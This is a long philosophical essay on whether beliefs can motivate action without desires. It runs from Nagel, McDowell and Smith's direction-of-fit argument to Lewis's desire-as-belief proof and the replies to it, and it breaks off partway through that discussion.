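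Davidson used "pro attitude" very broadly, to cover a lifelong love of children, a passing urge, moral views and aesthetic principles. It also covers the yen of a man who has wanted all his life to drink a can of paint but never believes it worth doing, even as he gives in. This breadth made the theory easy to accept, but it left Hume's question open. Suppose James goes to church to please his mother. Davidson thought James must have a pro attitude towards pleasing her, but might either enjoy doing so or think it his duty. A Humean will say that thinking it his duty moves James only if he also wants to do his duty. An opponent can say that James's belief about his duty is itself the pro attitude.

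### Acting on what we recognise

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel argued against the Humean theory in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). He distinguished unmotivated desires, such as hunger, from motivated desires, which we reach by deliberating. His best example of a motivated desire comes from prudence. Suppose I don't want milk today, but I know that I will want some tomorrow and won't feel like going out then, so I go to the shop now. Nagel agreed that I must want to provide for tomorrow. But he thought that we attribute this desire to me only because I acted on my belief about tomorrow. That I have the desire "simply follows from the fact that these considerations motivate me." On this view, recognising a future need explains both my desire and my trip to the shop, and no earlier desire is needed.

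Pigden, in *A Niggle at Nagel*, traces the influence of this passage on Philippa Foot, John McDowell and Jonathan Dancy, and argues that it proves very little. Even if it follows from my going to the shop to provide for tomorrow that I wanted to provide for tomorrow, my wanting this may still have had an effect. Similarly, it follows from a man's having sunburn that he has been in the sun, but the sun still caused the burn. Pigden concludes that Nagel has at most refuted one bad argument for the Humean view, namely that since we can always attribute a desire to someone who acts, a desire must cause every action. This seems right, so both sides need other evidence about what the desire does.

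The example is harder to dismiss than the argument. Smith accepted that I have a reason to prepare for tomorrow, but called it a normative reason, not a motivating one. For Smith, normative reasons are facts about what would be desirable. If he wants a Picasso and doesn't realise that the painting in front of him is one, he has a normative reason to buy it.

Gibbons (2009), in *You Gotta Do What You Gotta Do*, objects that it would be irrational to spend that much on a painting you have no interest in, so normative reasons of this kind don't make actions reasonable. My belief about tomorrow does make going to the shop reasonable, even if I turn out not to want the milk. The belief therefore looks much more like a motivating reason than Smith allows. The example doesn't rule out the Humean reply that I have a standing desire for my own future welfare. Nagel and the Humean disagree instead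 about someone who knows that she will go hungry tomorrow and doesn't care. Nagel thinks she is making a mistake, while a Humean thinks she only lacks a desire that most people have.

McDowell applied Nagel's point to moral virtue in a 1978 paper. Suppose a kind woman is leaving for a party when a friend telephones in distress. McDowell would say that her view of the situation is enough to make her stay. We can add that she wants to comfort her friend, but this only repeats that she saw her friend's distress as a reason and acted on it. *Categorical Moral Requirements* (2022) discusses McDowell's further idea that moral requirements "silence" other considerations. On this view, the fun she would have had at the party is no reason to go in these circumstances, rather than a reason outweighed by her friend's distress.

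McDowell thus denies that anyone could know the good and be indifferent to it. If another guest hears the same call and sees no reason to stay, he has not seen the situation as the kind woman sees it, even if he could report every word of the conversation. Smith thinks ordinary beliefs and desires explain her behaviour just as well. She reliably stays because kind people, by definition, want to help their friends. He also finds it incredible that she would lose her moral knowledge on a day when she was too low to act on it. McDowell could reply that on such a day she would remember the facts but no longer see them in the same light. But then we need some way of telling how she sees the facts other than watching whether she stays.

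Dancy, a British philosopher, went further than Nagel or McDowell, who allowed that desires sometimes help produce actions. In *Moral Reasons* (1993) he treated every desire as Nagel had treated the desire to provide for tomorrow. He and the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon hold that we act on considerations, such as the fact that a friend is in trouble, rather than on our states of mind. Scanlon holds that the desire to do something follows from judging that a consideration counts in favour of it.

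This fits the way people usually explain themselves. If I pour you a drink and you ask why, I will probably say that it will soothe your nerves, not that I want to soothe them. Davidson, who used this example, thought the first answer explains my action just as well and, if true, also justifies it. But he thought a consideration explains what I do only if I believe it. If you stepped on my toes and I didn't notice, that can't be why I stepped on yours. If I falsely believe you did, my belief can still explain my action.

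Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, agrees that when I help someone, I usually think about her need and not about my desire to help. But he argues that her need moves me only because I have a background desire and belief, and that we need the same states to explain creatures that act without deliberating. He also rejects Scanlon's claim that whatever moves us must seem to us to be a reason in favour of acting, because perverse people do some things because those things seem bad to them. Someone might choose a remark because it is cruel, without thinking that its cruelty counts in its favour.

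Perverse people are good evidence that not all motivation comes from judging that we have a reason, but they don't show that none of it does. *Moral Motivation*, a post on the blog Fake Nous, suggests that the Humean theory seems obvious only because of the beliefs we usually choose as examples. If I believe that the airport train is about to leave, I still need to know whether I want to go to the airport. But if I believe that it would be good to go to the airport, I already have an answer about what to do. A Humean will reply that I can believe it would be good to go and still not go.

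### Smith's argument

The British philosopher J. E. J. Altham invented the word "besire" in the 1980s for a single mental state that both represents how things are and motivates action. My judgement that I ought to visit my sister might be one. Nagel thought that a belief could produce a desire, whereas a besire would be a belief and a desire at once.

Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, argued that every motivating reason includes a desire. His argument has three steps:

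1. Having a motivating reason is, among other things, having a goal.
2. Having a goal is being in a state with which the world must fit.
3. Being in a state with which the world must fit is desiring.

It follows that having a motivating reason is, among other things, having a desire.

Smith explained "must fit" by what each state tends to do, so that he would not have to rely on a metaphor. A belief that *p* tends to go out of existence when the person has a perception with the content that not-*p*. A desire that *p* tends to endure, and disposes the person to bring it about that *p*. For example, if I believe there is milk in the fridge and then see an empty shelf, I will normally stop believing it. If I want there to be milk in the fridge, I will usually still want it after seeing the empty shelf, and may go to the shop.

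The conclusion isn't enough to defeat Smith's opponents. Nagel agreed that everyone who acts has a desire, and a believer in besires can say that a besire is one kind of desire. Philip Pettit replied in *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987) that Smith had not brought out the issue that divides the two sides, and that his arguments would not settle it. To refute the believer in besires, Smith has to show that no belief can also be a state that the world must fit. He argued that such a state would be "plain incoherent", because a perception that not-*p* would tend both to end it and to leave it in place.

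This would be a serious problem for a state that was both a belief that *p* and a desire that *p*. But Bromwich (2009), in *Clearing conceptual space for cognitivist motivational internalism*, points out that a besire can be a belief in one proposition and a desire for another. If I believe that adultery is wrong, a decisive reason to think otherwise would make me give up the belief. But as long as I have it, the belief disposes me to be faithful, not to make adultery wrong. The same perception therefore need not have two opposite effects, and besires are at least coherent.

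### Mirages and football fans

Sobel and Copp ask what Smith's definition means by a perception with the content that not-*p*. If having one involves believing that not-*p*, the definition is circular, because it uses belief to explain what a belief is. If a perception is only an appearance, the definition gives the wrong answer in many cases. For example, an experienced driver who sees what looks like a puddle on the road on a hot day has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry.

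Some beliefs survive much stronger appearances than this. Fred is sure that it won't rain, although he admits that the black clouds make it look as if it will. Nicole is sure that God exists, although she admits that the amount of evil in the world makes it look otherwise. Jim will not let any appearance shake his belief that 2 + 2 = 4. None of these states tends to go out of existence, as Smith's definition requires of a belief, but it would be absurd to say that Fred, Nicole and Jim only wish these things were true.

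Desires can also disappear when they should endure. Sue, a fair-weather fan, supports the San Francisco 49ers as long as they are winning and loses interest when they start to lose, but while she supports them she does want them to win. Smith had suggested that we might identify awkward desires by how people bet, since someone who wants a thing will buy a ticket in a lottery that offers it as a prize. This doesn't help with Sue, because she wants the 49ers to beat their opponents, and a victory awarded to them as a prize would not count.

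Sobel and Copp try to repair the definition by requiring the person to regard the perception as evidence against *p*. But to regard it as evidence against *p* is to have a belief about it, so the definition is circular again. They also try allowing any state with the content that not-*p*. This fails because desires and contentment can end states that aren't beliefs. If I come to want not to visit Paris, I may drop my intention to go there. If I become content with never having seen Paris, I may stop wanting to see it.

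Gibbons doubts that the definition fits even ordinary desires. Suppose I hope my team won last night and then hear on the radio that it lost. My hope doesn't persist and dispose me to bring it about that the team won. Or suppose I want to eat soon and learn that I can't. I may then want to eat as soon as I can, which is the next best thing. But beliefs can change in the same way. If I believe a friend is at home and find that she isn't, I may conclude that she will be home soon.

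As Gibbons points out, Smith can't argue for the Humean theory from the premise that desires still differ from beliefs in that desires dispose us to act and beliefs do not, because that premise is the Humean theory itself.

Another option is to define beliefs and desires by what they ought to do. The philosopher Nick Zangwill proposed that a state is a belief that *p* only if the experience that *p* would make it rational, and a desire that *p* only if it would, by itself, make it rational to intend to bring *p* about. Sobel and Copp reply that Zangwill also has to explain what counts as an experience, and will face the same choice between circularity and counterexamples. They also think he has the explanation backwards. Murder is wrong because of what murderers do, and we can describe what they do without calling it wrong. In the same way, they argue, we should respond to evidence in forming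 beliefs because of what beliefs are, so this rule can't explain what beliefs are.

The idea that the world ought to fit our desires is also less plausible than it sounds. Anscombe imagined a shopping list for Oxford that includes tackle for catching sharks. If no shop there sells it and the shopper comes home without any, the mistake is in the list. When we want something other than an action of our own, there may be no mistake at all. Gibbons observes that if I want it to rain and the day stays dry, nothing is wrong with the weather. Sometimes the most sensible response to a desire that can't be satisfied is to do whatever will help us get over it.

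These objections weaken the proof more than the distinction. Smith said that his definition was rough, and people do usually give up beliefs they see are false, while they usually keep their desires after a disappointment. But a rough generalisation about typical beliefs can't establish the third step of the argument, because moral beliefs might be untypical.

### Depression and weakness of will

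Even if besires are coherent, Smith thinks that people don't have them. If my judgement that I ought to help a friend were the same state as my motivation to help her, I could never have one without the other. But a depressed person can apparently keep all her old opinions about what is worth doing and lose any motivation to do it. Smith takes this point from the philosopher Michael Stocker and regards it as "a fact of ordinary moral experience". He says the same of weakness of will, in which people consider the facts that used to move them without being motivated. *Against a Besire Theory of Moral Judgment* similarly argues that a change in bodily condition can end the desire while the belief remains.

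Bromwich replies that Smith has assumed what he needs to prove. We know that depressed people say they ought to do things and then don't do them, but we don't know that they still fully believe or understand what they say. She cites psychological studies in which depressed people think irrationally and judge themselves, their surroundings and their future too negatively. These studies are a fair reason to be wary of what people say about themselves, but a depressed woman may be far too gloomy about her prospects and still know perfectly well that she ought to ring her mother. Smith needs only one clear case like this, so the studies would refute him only if they showed that there are none.

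Alex Gregory gives a better answer in *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*. He thinks that to desire to do something just is to believe that you have a normative reason to do it. His example is Sally, who smokes although she knows that she has very good reasons to stop. Sally wants to stop. If we asked her whether she would prefer to stop or go on, she would surely say that she would prefer to stop, and this is why she finds her situation so frustrating. She has the desire but not enough motivation. Gregory compares desire to beer, since desire has the power to motivate people but doesn't always do so, just as beer has the power to make people drunk but doesn't always do so. A depressed person could likewise want to see her friends but not get out of bed.

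Humeans can hardly object to this distinction, because they need it too. Most of a person's desires have no effect on what she is doing at any given moment. If a desire can exist without motivating, so can a besire. This much weakens Smith's objection, but it also gives rationalists less than many of them wanted. On Gregory's view, a person who knows that she has a reason to be kind must have some desire to be kind, but she may feel no motivation to act on it.

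Davidson had explained weakness of will differently in a 1969 essay, where he argued that the reason with the greatest causal strength need not be the one the agent thinks best. Sally can therefore judge that her reasons for stopping are better and still light another cigarette, because her desire for one is the stronger cause. Both accounts fit Sally's behaviour, so her case doesn't help us decide between them.

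### If desires were beliefs

Gregory identifies desires with beliefs mainly because desires respond to evidence. If you want to vote Conservative, I might change your mind by showing you that you have no good reason to. If I offer you a spare plane ticket to China, you will decide whether you want it by thinking about the sights, the food and the weather. This view also makes three attractive claims consistent: moral judgements are beliefs, moral judgements can motivate us, and only desires can motivate us.

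A Humean can explain the plane ticket just as easily. You want to go because you already want to see new places and eat new food, and you have learned that China offers plenty of both. It would be harder for a Humean to explain why someone who wanted something for its own sake stopped wanting it simply because they became convinced there was no reason to want it. Gregory's examples don't show that this happens.

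Hunger looks like a counterexample to Gregory's view, because it comes over us whatever we believe. He replies by distinguishing the feeling in the stomach from the desire to eat. We often want to eat without having that feeling, for example when we order dessert. Someone on a religious fast may have the feeling but not want to eat, because she doesn't regard her hunger as a reason to eat. Gregory adds that when we are hungry, we usually want to eat because we take our hunger to be a reason for eating. This seems true of most adults but less plausible for newborn babies.

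Temptation is a bigger problem for Gregory. *Desire, disagreement, and corporate mental states* (2023) takes up Avery Archer's example of a person who wants to smoke while believing that he has no reason to smoke. Gregory can explain ordinary conflicts between desires, because a person may have one reason to go out and another to stay in. He can't explain the smoker's conflict in this way, because if the smoker's desire is a belief that he has a reason to smoke, the smoker believes both that he has a reason and that he has none.

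People do sometimes hold contradictory beliefs, and Gregory thinks that beliefs can be as stubborn as desires. *Desire, disagreement, and corporate mental states* replies that a state that doesn't respond to evidence isn't a belief. But by that standard Nicole doesn't believe in God, which is hard to accept. The paper also suggests a better reply, which is that nobody treats a desire as an opinion about the facts. The smoker would not say that because he wants a cigarette, there must be something to be said for having one. If he discovered that he held two contradictory beliefs about the date of a meeting, he would try to find out which was true, but when he is tempted to smoke there is no such fact for him to check.

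Gregory leaves for another occasion David Lewis's mathematical argument that desires cannot be beliefs about the good.

### If every belief could motivate

Philosophers who think moral beliefs motivate have to explain how those beliefs differ from other beliefs. Bromwich avoids this problem by arguing that all beliefs can motivate. In one example, Carole asks David whether the knives and forks are on the table. He believes they are, and says "Yes". A Humean will say he also wanted to be honest or helpful. Bromwich thinks his belief is enough to motivate his answer unless something interferes, such as a desire to give Carole the silent treatment. If asked afterwards whether he wanted to tell her the truth, David may well say he had no special desire to and just answered the question.

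Bromwich admits that so far the two explanations are equally good. To decide between them, she imagines that David hears the question and says nothing. A Humean could say that he believed the cutlery was on the table and had no desire either way, so he didn't answer. This explanation would be very odd, and we would assume that he had some reason to keep quiet. The Humean might answer that people have a standing desire to cooperate in conversation. Bromwich doubts that everyone has this desire. If you ask a three-year-old whether that is jam on her hands, she may say yes, although she is too young to want to cooperate in conversation. But a three-year-old can want to please you or to join in, and either desire would explain her answer.

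Bromwich also appeals to research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their thoughts conflict. In a 1959 experiment, the psychologists Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith paid students to tell the next person that a boring task was enjoyable. Those paid one dollar later rated the task as more enjoyable than those paid twenty did, apparently because they had less excuse for what they had said. Bromwich thinks such findings indicate what would happen to David's belief if he acted as though it were false.

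The experiment seems to me to favour the Humean at least as much. Festinger compared the effort to reduce dissonance with the effort to reduce hunger or thirst. In his theory, conflicting thoughts cause an unpleasant feeling, which motivates people to reduce the conflict. Humeans count an aversion to such a feeling as a desire.

Even if Bromwich is right about David, her argument suggests only that someone who believes adultery is wrong will say so when asked, other things being equal. It doesn't show that the same belief will make him faithful. She recognises a similar gap between belief and action in her example of Mary, who believes there is a fire in the kitchen. The belief disposes Mary to act as if there is a fire, but she could do this by smothering the flames, calling the fire brigade or jumping up and down and screaming. Something else has to determine which she does.

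Some philosophers define belief in a way that rules out Bromwich's view. Robert Stalnaker holds that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy your desires if the belief were true. Beliefs then need desires by definition. His definition is close to how decision theorists think of credences, but someone who doubts that beliefs need desires has no reason to accept it.

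### Explaining how people deliberate

In *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, Sinhababu (2009) claims only that the Humean theory is true of human beings, not that every possible agent must have desires. He claims that it gives the simplest explanation of how we deliberate and act. The usual Humean claim is that action requires a desire and a means-end belief. Sinhababu adds a principle he calls "Desire Out? Desire In!": reasoning can change a desire only if it starts from another desire.

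The principle matters because of a puzzle Smith made famous in *The Moral Problem* (1994). Moral judgements seem to be beliefs, they seem to motivate us, and Hume seems to have shown that beliefs do not motivate by themselves. Smith proposed that a belief about what we would want if we were fully rational can produce a new desire. If Sinhababu's principle is true, human beings cannot form desires this way, and we must give up either the idea that moral judgements are beliefs or the idea that they motivate us by their nature.

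Gibbons attacks a version of the same principle. He takes the Humean to claim that it is never reasonable to move from beliefs alone to an action or a desire, so one reasonable example would refute the theory. If I believe that it is raining and take an umbrella, my action makes sense only given my other states of mind, such as a wish to stay dry. But suppose I believe that I am rationally required to take the umbrella, and I take it. It is hard to see what would be unreasonable about this, or what desire I would also need.

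I think Gibbons is probably right that it would be reasonable to go straight from "I must" to acting. But Sinhababu can accept this, because his claim is about what actually happens when people reason. It could still be true that human beings do this only when they care about doing what they must.

To find out whether they do, we need a way to detect a desire without relying on the action it is supposed to explain. Philosophers often use "desire" for any state that motivates, as PhilPapers' *desire and motivation* notes, and in that sense every action trivially involves one. Sinhababu's account is more demanding. Besides motivating us, a desire makes us feel pleasure when what we want becomes more likely and displeasure when it becomes less likely. It also draws our attention to whatever we connect with its object. If you walk hungry into a kitchen with a coconut cream pie on the table, you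 will notice the pie and not the hum of the refrigerator.

Desires also become stronger when we picture their objects vividly. Sinhababu repeats Hume's story about the Athenian leader Themistocles, who had a secret plan to burn the ships of the other Greek states. The Athenians let only Aristides hear the plan, and when he reported that it would be very advantageous but unjust, they unanimously rejected it. A historian had taken this as proof of their passion for justice. Hume thought they gave up the advantage easily because Aristides had described it in general terms. If they had been able to imagine the burning ships and the raids on the coast, they might have voted differently.

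This is some evidence for the Humean view. Two people could agree about how good a plan is but differ greatly in how much they want it, because only one of them has pictured it. If wanting were just believing that we have a reason, it would be surprising for a picture that adds no new reason to make such a difference. Gregory could reply that the picture makes people believe they have a stronger reason, but he would then have to explain why picturing something so often makes us want it more, even when we know we have learned nothing new.

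Sinhababu uses the same features to explain the feeling of obligation, which some philosophers consider quite unlike desire. He points out that desires come in two kinds. When we want a good meal, we look forward to it with delight and feel disappointed if we miss it. The other kind is aversion, such as not wanting to miss a flight, which makes us anxious beforehand and relieved when we catch it. A sense of duty can feel much more like this anxiety than like looking forward to a meal, so an aversion to doing wrong can explain it without a special moral kind of motivation.

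Sinhababu's view is also falsifiable, which is a strength. If someone regularly did her duty, but felt no pleasure or relief afterwards, no discomfort at the thought of failing, and no tendency to notice when duty called, it would be hard to maintain that a desire was moving her. The weakness is that a Humean can explain such a case by appealing to Hume's calm passions. A Humean who does this whenever the usual signs are missing is again inferring the desire from the action.

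Timothy Schroeder has looked for evidence in the brain, and identifies desires with the workings of its reward system, in which cells that release dopamine affect both what we learn and which movements we make. In Parkinson's disease many of these cells die, and patients find it hard to start moving even when they know what they have reason to do. Schroeder argues that beliefs are therefore unlikely to cause actions by a route that bypasses desire. An opponent could accept that every action depends on the reward system but suggest that a moral belief can act on that system without an earlier desire. The effects of Parkinson's disease don't rule this out, because they show only what happens when the last part of the route to action fails.

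### Smith after thirty years

Smith still holds that pairs of desires and means-end beliefs explain our actions, but he has changed his mind about how to criticise a desire for something wanted for its own sake. In *The Moral Problem* he argued that such a desire is open to criticism unless everyone would share it once they were free of ignorance, error and incoherence. He now calls this approach a dead end. Smith also explained reasons by what a rational person would want. Strandberg wrote in 2024 that philosophers now commonly reverse this and explain rationality as responding to reasons.

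Smith's new argument starts from what an agent is. A person who wonders whether she can know anything by reflection alone has a desire to find out, and she believes she can satisfy it by thinking about the question. When she does so and discovers that she exists, she uses two capacities, one for knowing what the world is like and one for satisfying her desires in it. Smith thinks that we are agents because we have and use these capacities, and that agents of this kind who can reflect are subject to moral requirements. He concludes that we must either accept these requirements or deny that we have any thoughts with content.

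If this argument works, Hume was wrong to think that no desire for an end is contrary to reason, but he could still have been right about motivation. Pigden imagines a rational mantis from Mars that enjoys eating human brains and knows that it is wrong to eat them. Smith could argue that the mantis's appetite is open to rational criticism, and the mantis could understand the argument and agree. On the Humean theory, it would still need a desire to stop. We could insist that a mantis that goes on eating isn't really rational, but relabelling it wouldn't stop it from eating. Pigden regards this sort of move, when Foot makes it, as too easy a way to win.

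## Lewis's argument that desires cannot be beliefs about the good (1988 to the present)

In 1988 the American philosopher David Lewis published a mathematical argument that desires cannot be beliefs about the good. *Desire as belief* (1999), a reprint of the paper, opens with an example in which your department must hire a philosopher, either Meane or Neiss. Neiss is your old friend and would be a pleasant, fair-minded colleague. Meane is the opposite but slightly better at philosophy. You vote for Meane because you believe that hiring Meane would be good, all things considered, and you seem to have acted against everything you want. Lewis replied that you did want to hire the best candidate. This desire was cold, in that you felt no enthusiasm, but Humeans never said that only warm desires can move us.

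An opponent could agree that you had this cold desire but say it was just your belief that hiring Meane would be good. On this view, the belief is a besire, which is both a belief and a desire. Lewis wanted to refute this view and the more cautious view that such a belief always brings the desire with it.

We can be more or less sure that something is good, and we can want it more or less, so Lewis turned the view into an equation. For every proposition *A* he supposed that there is another proposition, *A*°, which we can read as "*A* is good". The desire-as-belief thesis is that for every rational agent

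V(*A*) = C(*A*°)

where C is the agent's credence and V is desirability as Jeffrey defined it, on a scale from 0 to 1. If you are 60% sure that it would be good to hire Meane, you should want Meane hired to degree 0.6. Lewis treated goodness as all or nothing, to keep things simple.

*A*° must also be the same proposition whatever the agent believes. Hájek and Pettit (2004) make this explicit in *Desire Beyond Belief* by stating that for each *A* there is an *A*° such that, for every pair of credence and desirability functions, the equation holds. Several replies to Lewis depend on changing the order of these quantifiers.

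### The proof

Lewis gave a simpler proof in 1996, which *Desire as belief II* (1999) reprints. Suppose a rational agent satisfies the equation and then learns that *A* is true. If the thesis states a requirement of rationality, she must still satisfy it. Her new credence in *A*° is her old credence in *A*° given *A*. Her desire for *A* stays the same, because Jeffrey's formula averages over the ways *A* could be true, weighted by how likely each is if *A* is true. Learning *A* doesn't change those weights, and Lewis argued that it doesn't change the values either. It follows that

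V(*A*) = C(*A*° | *A*)

and, since V(*A*) also equals C(*A*°), that

C(*A*° | *A*) = C(*A*°)

This means that *A* and *A*° are probabilistically independent, so nothing can be evidence of its own goodness. *Doing What Is Best* (Piller 2000) gives a counterexample. John goes to parties only when he is in a good mood, and when he is in a good mood the party is a success. His arrival is therefore evidence that it is good that he came.

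Even an agent who starts out with this independence will lose it by learning ordinary things. Suppose the department has made its choice but you haven't heard the result. A colleague you trust tells you only that if Meane didn't get the job, hiring Meane would have been good. This rules out the possibility that Meane didn't get the job and hiring Meane would not have been good. In Lewis's notation, you have learned "*A* or *A*°". You then divide your credence in each remaining possibility by 0.8, so that your credences add up to 1.

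| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Meane got the job, and this is good | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| Meane got the job, and this is not good | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Meane didn't get it, but hiring Meane would have been good | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| Meane didn't get it, and hiring Meane would not have been good | 0.2 | 0 |
| Credence that hiring Meane is good | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| The same credence, given that Meane got the job | 0.6 | 0.6 |
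| Desirability of Meane getting the job | 0.6 | 0.6 |

You are now 75% sure that hiring Meane is good, but you want it only to degree 0.6. To keep the equation, you would have to break the usual rule for learning from evidence, and Lewis thought it much more reasonable to give up the equation. Hájek and Pettit add that requiring the two numbers only to be close or proportional doesn't help, because other evidence can make them differ much more.

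The 1988 proof is more complicated because it also covers evidence that makes a proposition more likely without making it certain. If *e* is your new credence in some proposition *E*, your credence in *A*° becomes

*e* × C(*A*° | *E*) + (1 − *e*) × C(*A*° | not-*E*)

Plotted against *e*, this is a straight line. V(*A*) is the ratio of two such expressions, because changing *e* also changes the probability of *E* given *A*. V(*A*) can stay equal to the straight line only if *E* is no evidence about *A* or makes no difference to how desirable *A* is. As Piller puts it, no evidence could change both how likely you think *A* is and how much you want it.

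Lewis's counterexample uses characters from *The Pirates of Penzance*. Stanley has often escaped the pirates' anger by claiming to be an orphan, and Frederic finds out that Stanley isn't one. Frederic now thinks the pirates are more likely to be angry with Stanley. He also thinks Stanley deserves their anger, so he wants it more than he did before. This change is not irrational, but the desire-as-belief thesis rules it out.

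### Desire as expected goodness

Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, replied that neither Humeans nor their opponents need Lewis's equation. He thought both should accept the desire-as-expectation thesis, that a rational person desires a thing to the degree that she expects it to be good. If G*ᵍ* is the proposition that the world is good to degree *g*, the thesis is

V(*A*) = Σ *g* × C(G*ᵍ* | *A*)

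For example, suppose you think that if the department hires Meane, there is a 0.6 chance of a result that is good to degree 10 and a 0.4 chance of one that is good to degree 5. You should then want Meane hired to degree 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8.

This equation still holds after you learn something because all its credences are conditional on *A*. In the table, your colleague's remark changed your credence that hiring Meane is good, but not your credence that it is good given that Meane got the job. Lewis had argued in 1976 that in general there is no proposition whose credence always equals this conditional credence, which is what it would take to turn the expectation back into a belief. The credence of *A*°, for example, equaled the conditional credence only until you learned something.

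Bradley and Stefánsson (2016) show in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* that Broome's equation follows from Jeffrey's formula. To derive it, we only have to group possible worlds by value and add up the credences in each group. This makes the thesis safe but rather weak, because if the value of a world is just how much the agent likes it, every agent who obeys Jeffrey's theory satisfies the equation. Broome accepted this, and thought Humeans and their opponents disagree about what makes a world good, with Humeans tracing its goodness to people's desires.

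The thesis becomes more demanding if the standard of goodness is the same for everyone. Lewis considered a view of this kind, which he called Desire by Necessity:

V(*A*) = C(*G* | *A*)

where *G* is the proposition that something objectively good happens. He made no attempt to refute it. According to Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, Lewis called it "comparatively simple and unproblematic".

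He used this view to answer Huw Price, who had proposed in 1989 to replace C(*A*°) in the original equation with C(*A*° | *A*). Lewis argued that this amounts to Desire by Necessity. A fully specific possibility settles whether it is good, so your credence that it is good, given that it is actual, must be 1 or 0. If we let *G* be true in all the possibilities that get a 1, averaging over the ways *A* could be true gives C(*G* | *A*). Lewis concluded that Price had found a form of anti-Humeanism, but "not the right form". On Campbell's reading, Lewis had in mind a more modest opponent, who thinks that an agent's beliefs fix her desires but that equally rational and well-informed agents can want different things.

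Clarke and the other rationalists Hume opposed thought that the same things are good for every rational mind. Strangely, Lewis's proof does not refute that view.

### Causes and evidence

Price also gave an example in which the news that something has happened is better than the thing itself seemed beforehand. He imagined being the only heir of his Aunt Agatha, whose death would please him only if he inherited a fortune. He will inherit one unless there is a recession, but Agatha would hate to die in a recession and will try to stay alive until it ends.

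Suppose a recession is as likely as not, and Agatha has a 0.1 chance of dying this year if there is one and a 0.3 chance if there isn't. Price's credence that her death would be good, in his selfish sense, is 0.5. But if he heard that she had died, he would think a recession less likely, so the desirability of her death in Jeffrey's theory is 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.05) = 0.75.

Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, suggest that an opponent of Hume could escape Lewis's proof by adopting causal decision theory, which evaluates *A* by what it would bring about and ignores what it is merely evidence for. Agatha's death would have no effect on the economy, so the probability of a recession stays at 0.5 in the calculation. Her death therefore has a value of 0.5, the same as Price's credence that it would be good. If she dies, the value and the credence both rise to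 0.75, so the equation still holds.

Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, argues that this escape fails on most versions of causal decision theory. If an agent is certain about what depends on her acts and how, causal and ordinary calculations give the same answer, and Lewis's proof applies again. A defender could reply that a full account of what depends on her acts would include whether their results would be good. An agent certain of all this would have no doubt about *A*°, but the proof requires her to have some.

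Williams finds one consistent version of the thesis, in which *A*° means "if *A* were true, things would be good" and value is calculated from credences in such conditionals. He thinks following it would lead to terrible decisions. According to some theories of conditionals, we can be certain that if a fair coin were flipped a billion times, it wouldn't land heads every time. An agent who relied on this certainty would play a game in which he goes to hell if every flip lands heads and otherwise wins one extra sweet.

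Byrne and Hájek offer two other replies to the proof. It may apply only to impossibly idealised agents, or decision theory may be unable to express what opponents of Hume believe. The first reply may exempt ordinary people, but it leaves a problem about ideal agents. The philosopher Graham Oddie thinks that anyone who regards moral judgements as beliefs will want an ideal agent's desires to be in harmony with those judgements. If Lewis is right and harmony means satisfying his equation, an ideal agent can't be both harmonious and rational.

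### More than two grades of goodness

Bradley and Stefánsson's simpler objection to the equation does not depend on learning. Two of your friends fall off a boat and will drown without help. You are 95% sure that saving either one would be good, so by the equation you want to save either one to degree 0.95. Saving both seems about twice as desirable, but you can't want that to a degree higher than 1, because no credence is higher than 1.

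If saving neither friend has a value of 0, calling it "twice as desirable" to save both as to save one means that you should be indifferent between saving one for certain and an even chance of saving both or neither. According to the equation, however, that gamble is worth at most 0.5, and you should refuse any such gamble with less than a 95% chance of saving both. If six friends are in the water and saving all six is six times as desirable as saving one, you can't be more than one-sixth sure that it would be good to save any one of them.

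This objection also works against the causal version of the equation. Lewis had already extended his proof to degrees of goodness, so it is not enough to reply that goodness comes in degrees and that a rational agent wants *A* to the degree that she expects *A* to be good.

In *Desire-as-belief revisited*, Bradley and List (2009) look for a way to keep *A* and *A*° independent. They separate facts about what happens from facts about what is good, and consider an agent who treats no fact of one kind as evidence about the other. Learning that Meane got the job will then never change the agent's credence that this is good. The proposition that caused the problem, "*A* or *A*°", mixes the two kinds of fact, so they don't allow the agent to learn it by itself.

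This shows that the thesis can be consistent, but the agent is odd. If the thesis applied to every factual proposition, learning that a fruit is rotten would not make her want to eat it less, because no fact about the fruit could change her credence that eating it is good. Bradley and List note that the thesis is least objectionable when it covers only complete descriptions of how the facts might be. The agent can then value eating the fruit as an average over the complete descriptions in which she eats it, and learning that it is rotten changes the average. But this is very close to Broome's view.

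Bradley and List also say that if a thing's happening is correlated with its being good, we shouldn't expect our desire for it to stay the same after we learn that it has happened. The proof assumes that the desire does stay the same. Bradley and Stefánsson call this assumption Invariance and reject it altogether. Lewis had defended it on the grounds that a fully specific possibility includes the facts about what is good in it. He said, for instance, that he would have to call a possibility good if in it pain were the only good thing and we were all about to suffer everlasting pain, although he was sure that pain is not good.

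Bradley and Stefánsson reply that Jeffrey's theory, which Lewis used, contradicts Invariance. Jeffrey measured desirability as the value of news, relative to a fixed neutral point. Once you are certain of something, hearing it is no longer news, so its desirability becomes neutral. For example, you are almost certain that you will survive the day, so the desirability of surviving it is close to neutral.

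Rejecting Invariance is not enough to preserve the equation. If everything you learn becomes neutral, the equation requires C(*A*° | *A*) to be the same number for every *A*. You would have to be exactly as sure that a massacre was good, given that it happened, as that a rescue was good, given that it happened. Bradley and Stefánsson run into a similar problem with Broome's thesis. They conclude that propositions such as "the world is good to degree 5" must change their content when an agent learns something, so that they are true in different worlds. The ranking of worlds by goodness can stay the same, just as moving the zero on a thermometer changes every reading but not which day was hottest. This seems right, but it also suggests an easier solution, which is to keep the zero fixed so that Broome's equation still holds after learning without any change in content.

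### Letting "good" shift

Hájek and Pettit accept Lewis's proof but think his opponents can avoid its conclusion by letting *A*° depend on the agent's state of mind. After your colleague's remark, your desire for Meane to get the job is 0.6 and your credence in the old *A*° is 0.75. If "hiring Meane is good" now expresses a different proposition, and your credence in it is 0.6, you still satisfy the equation.

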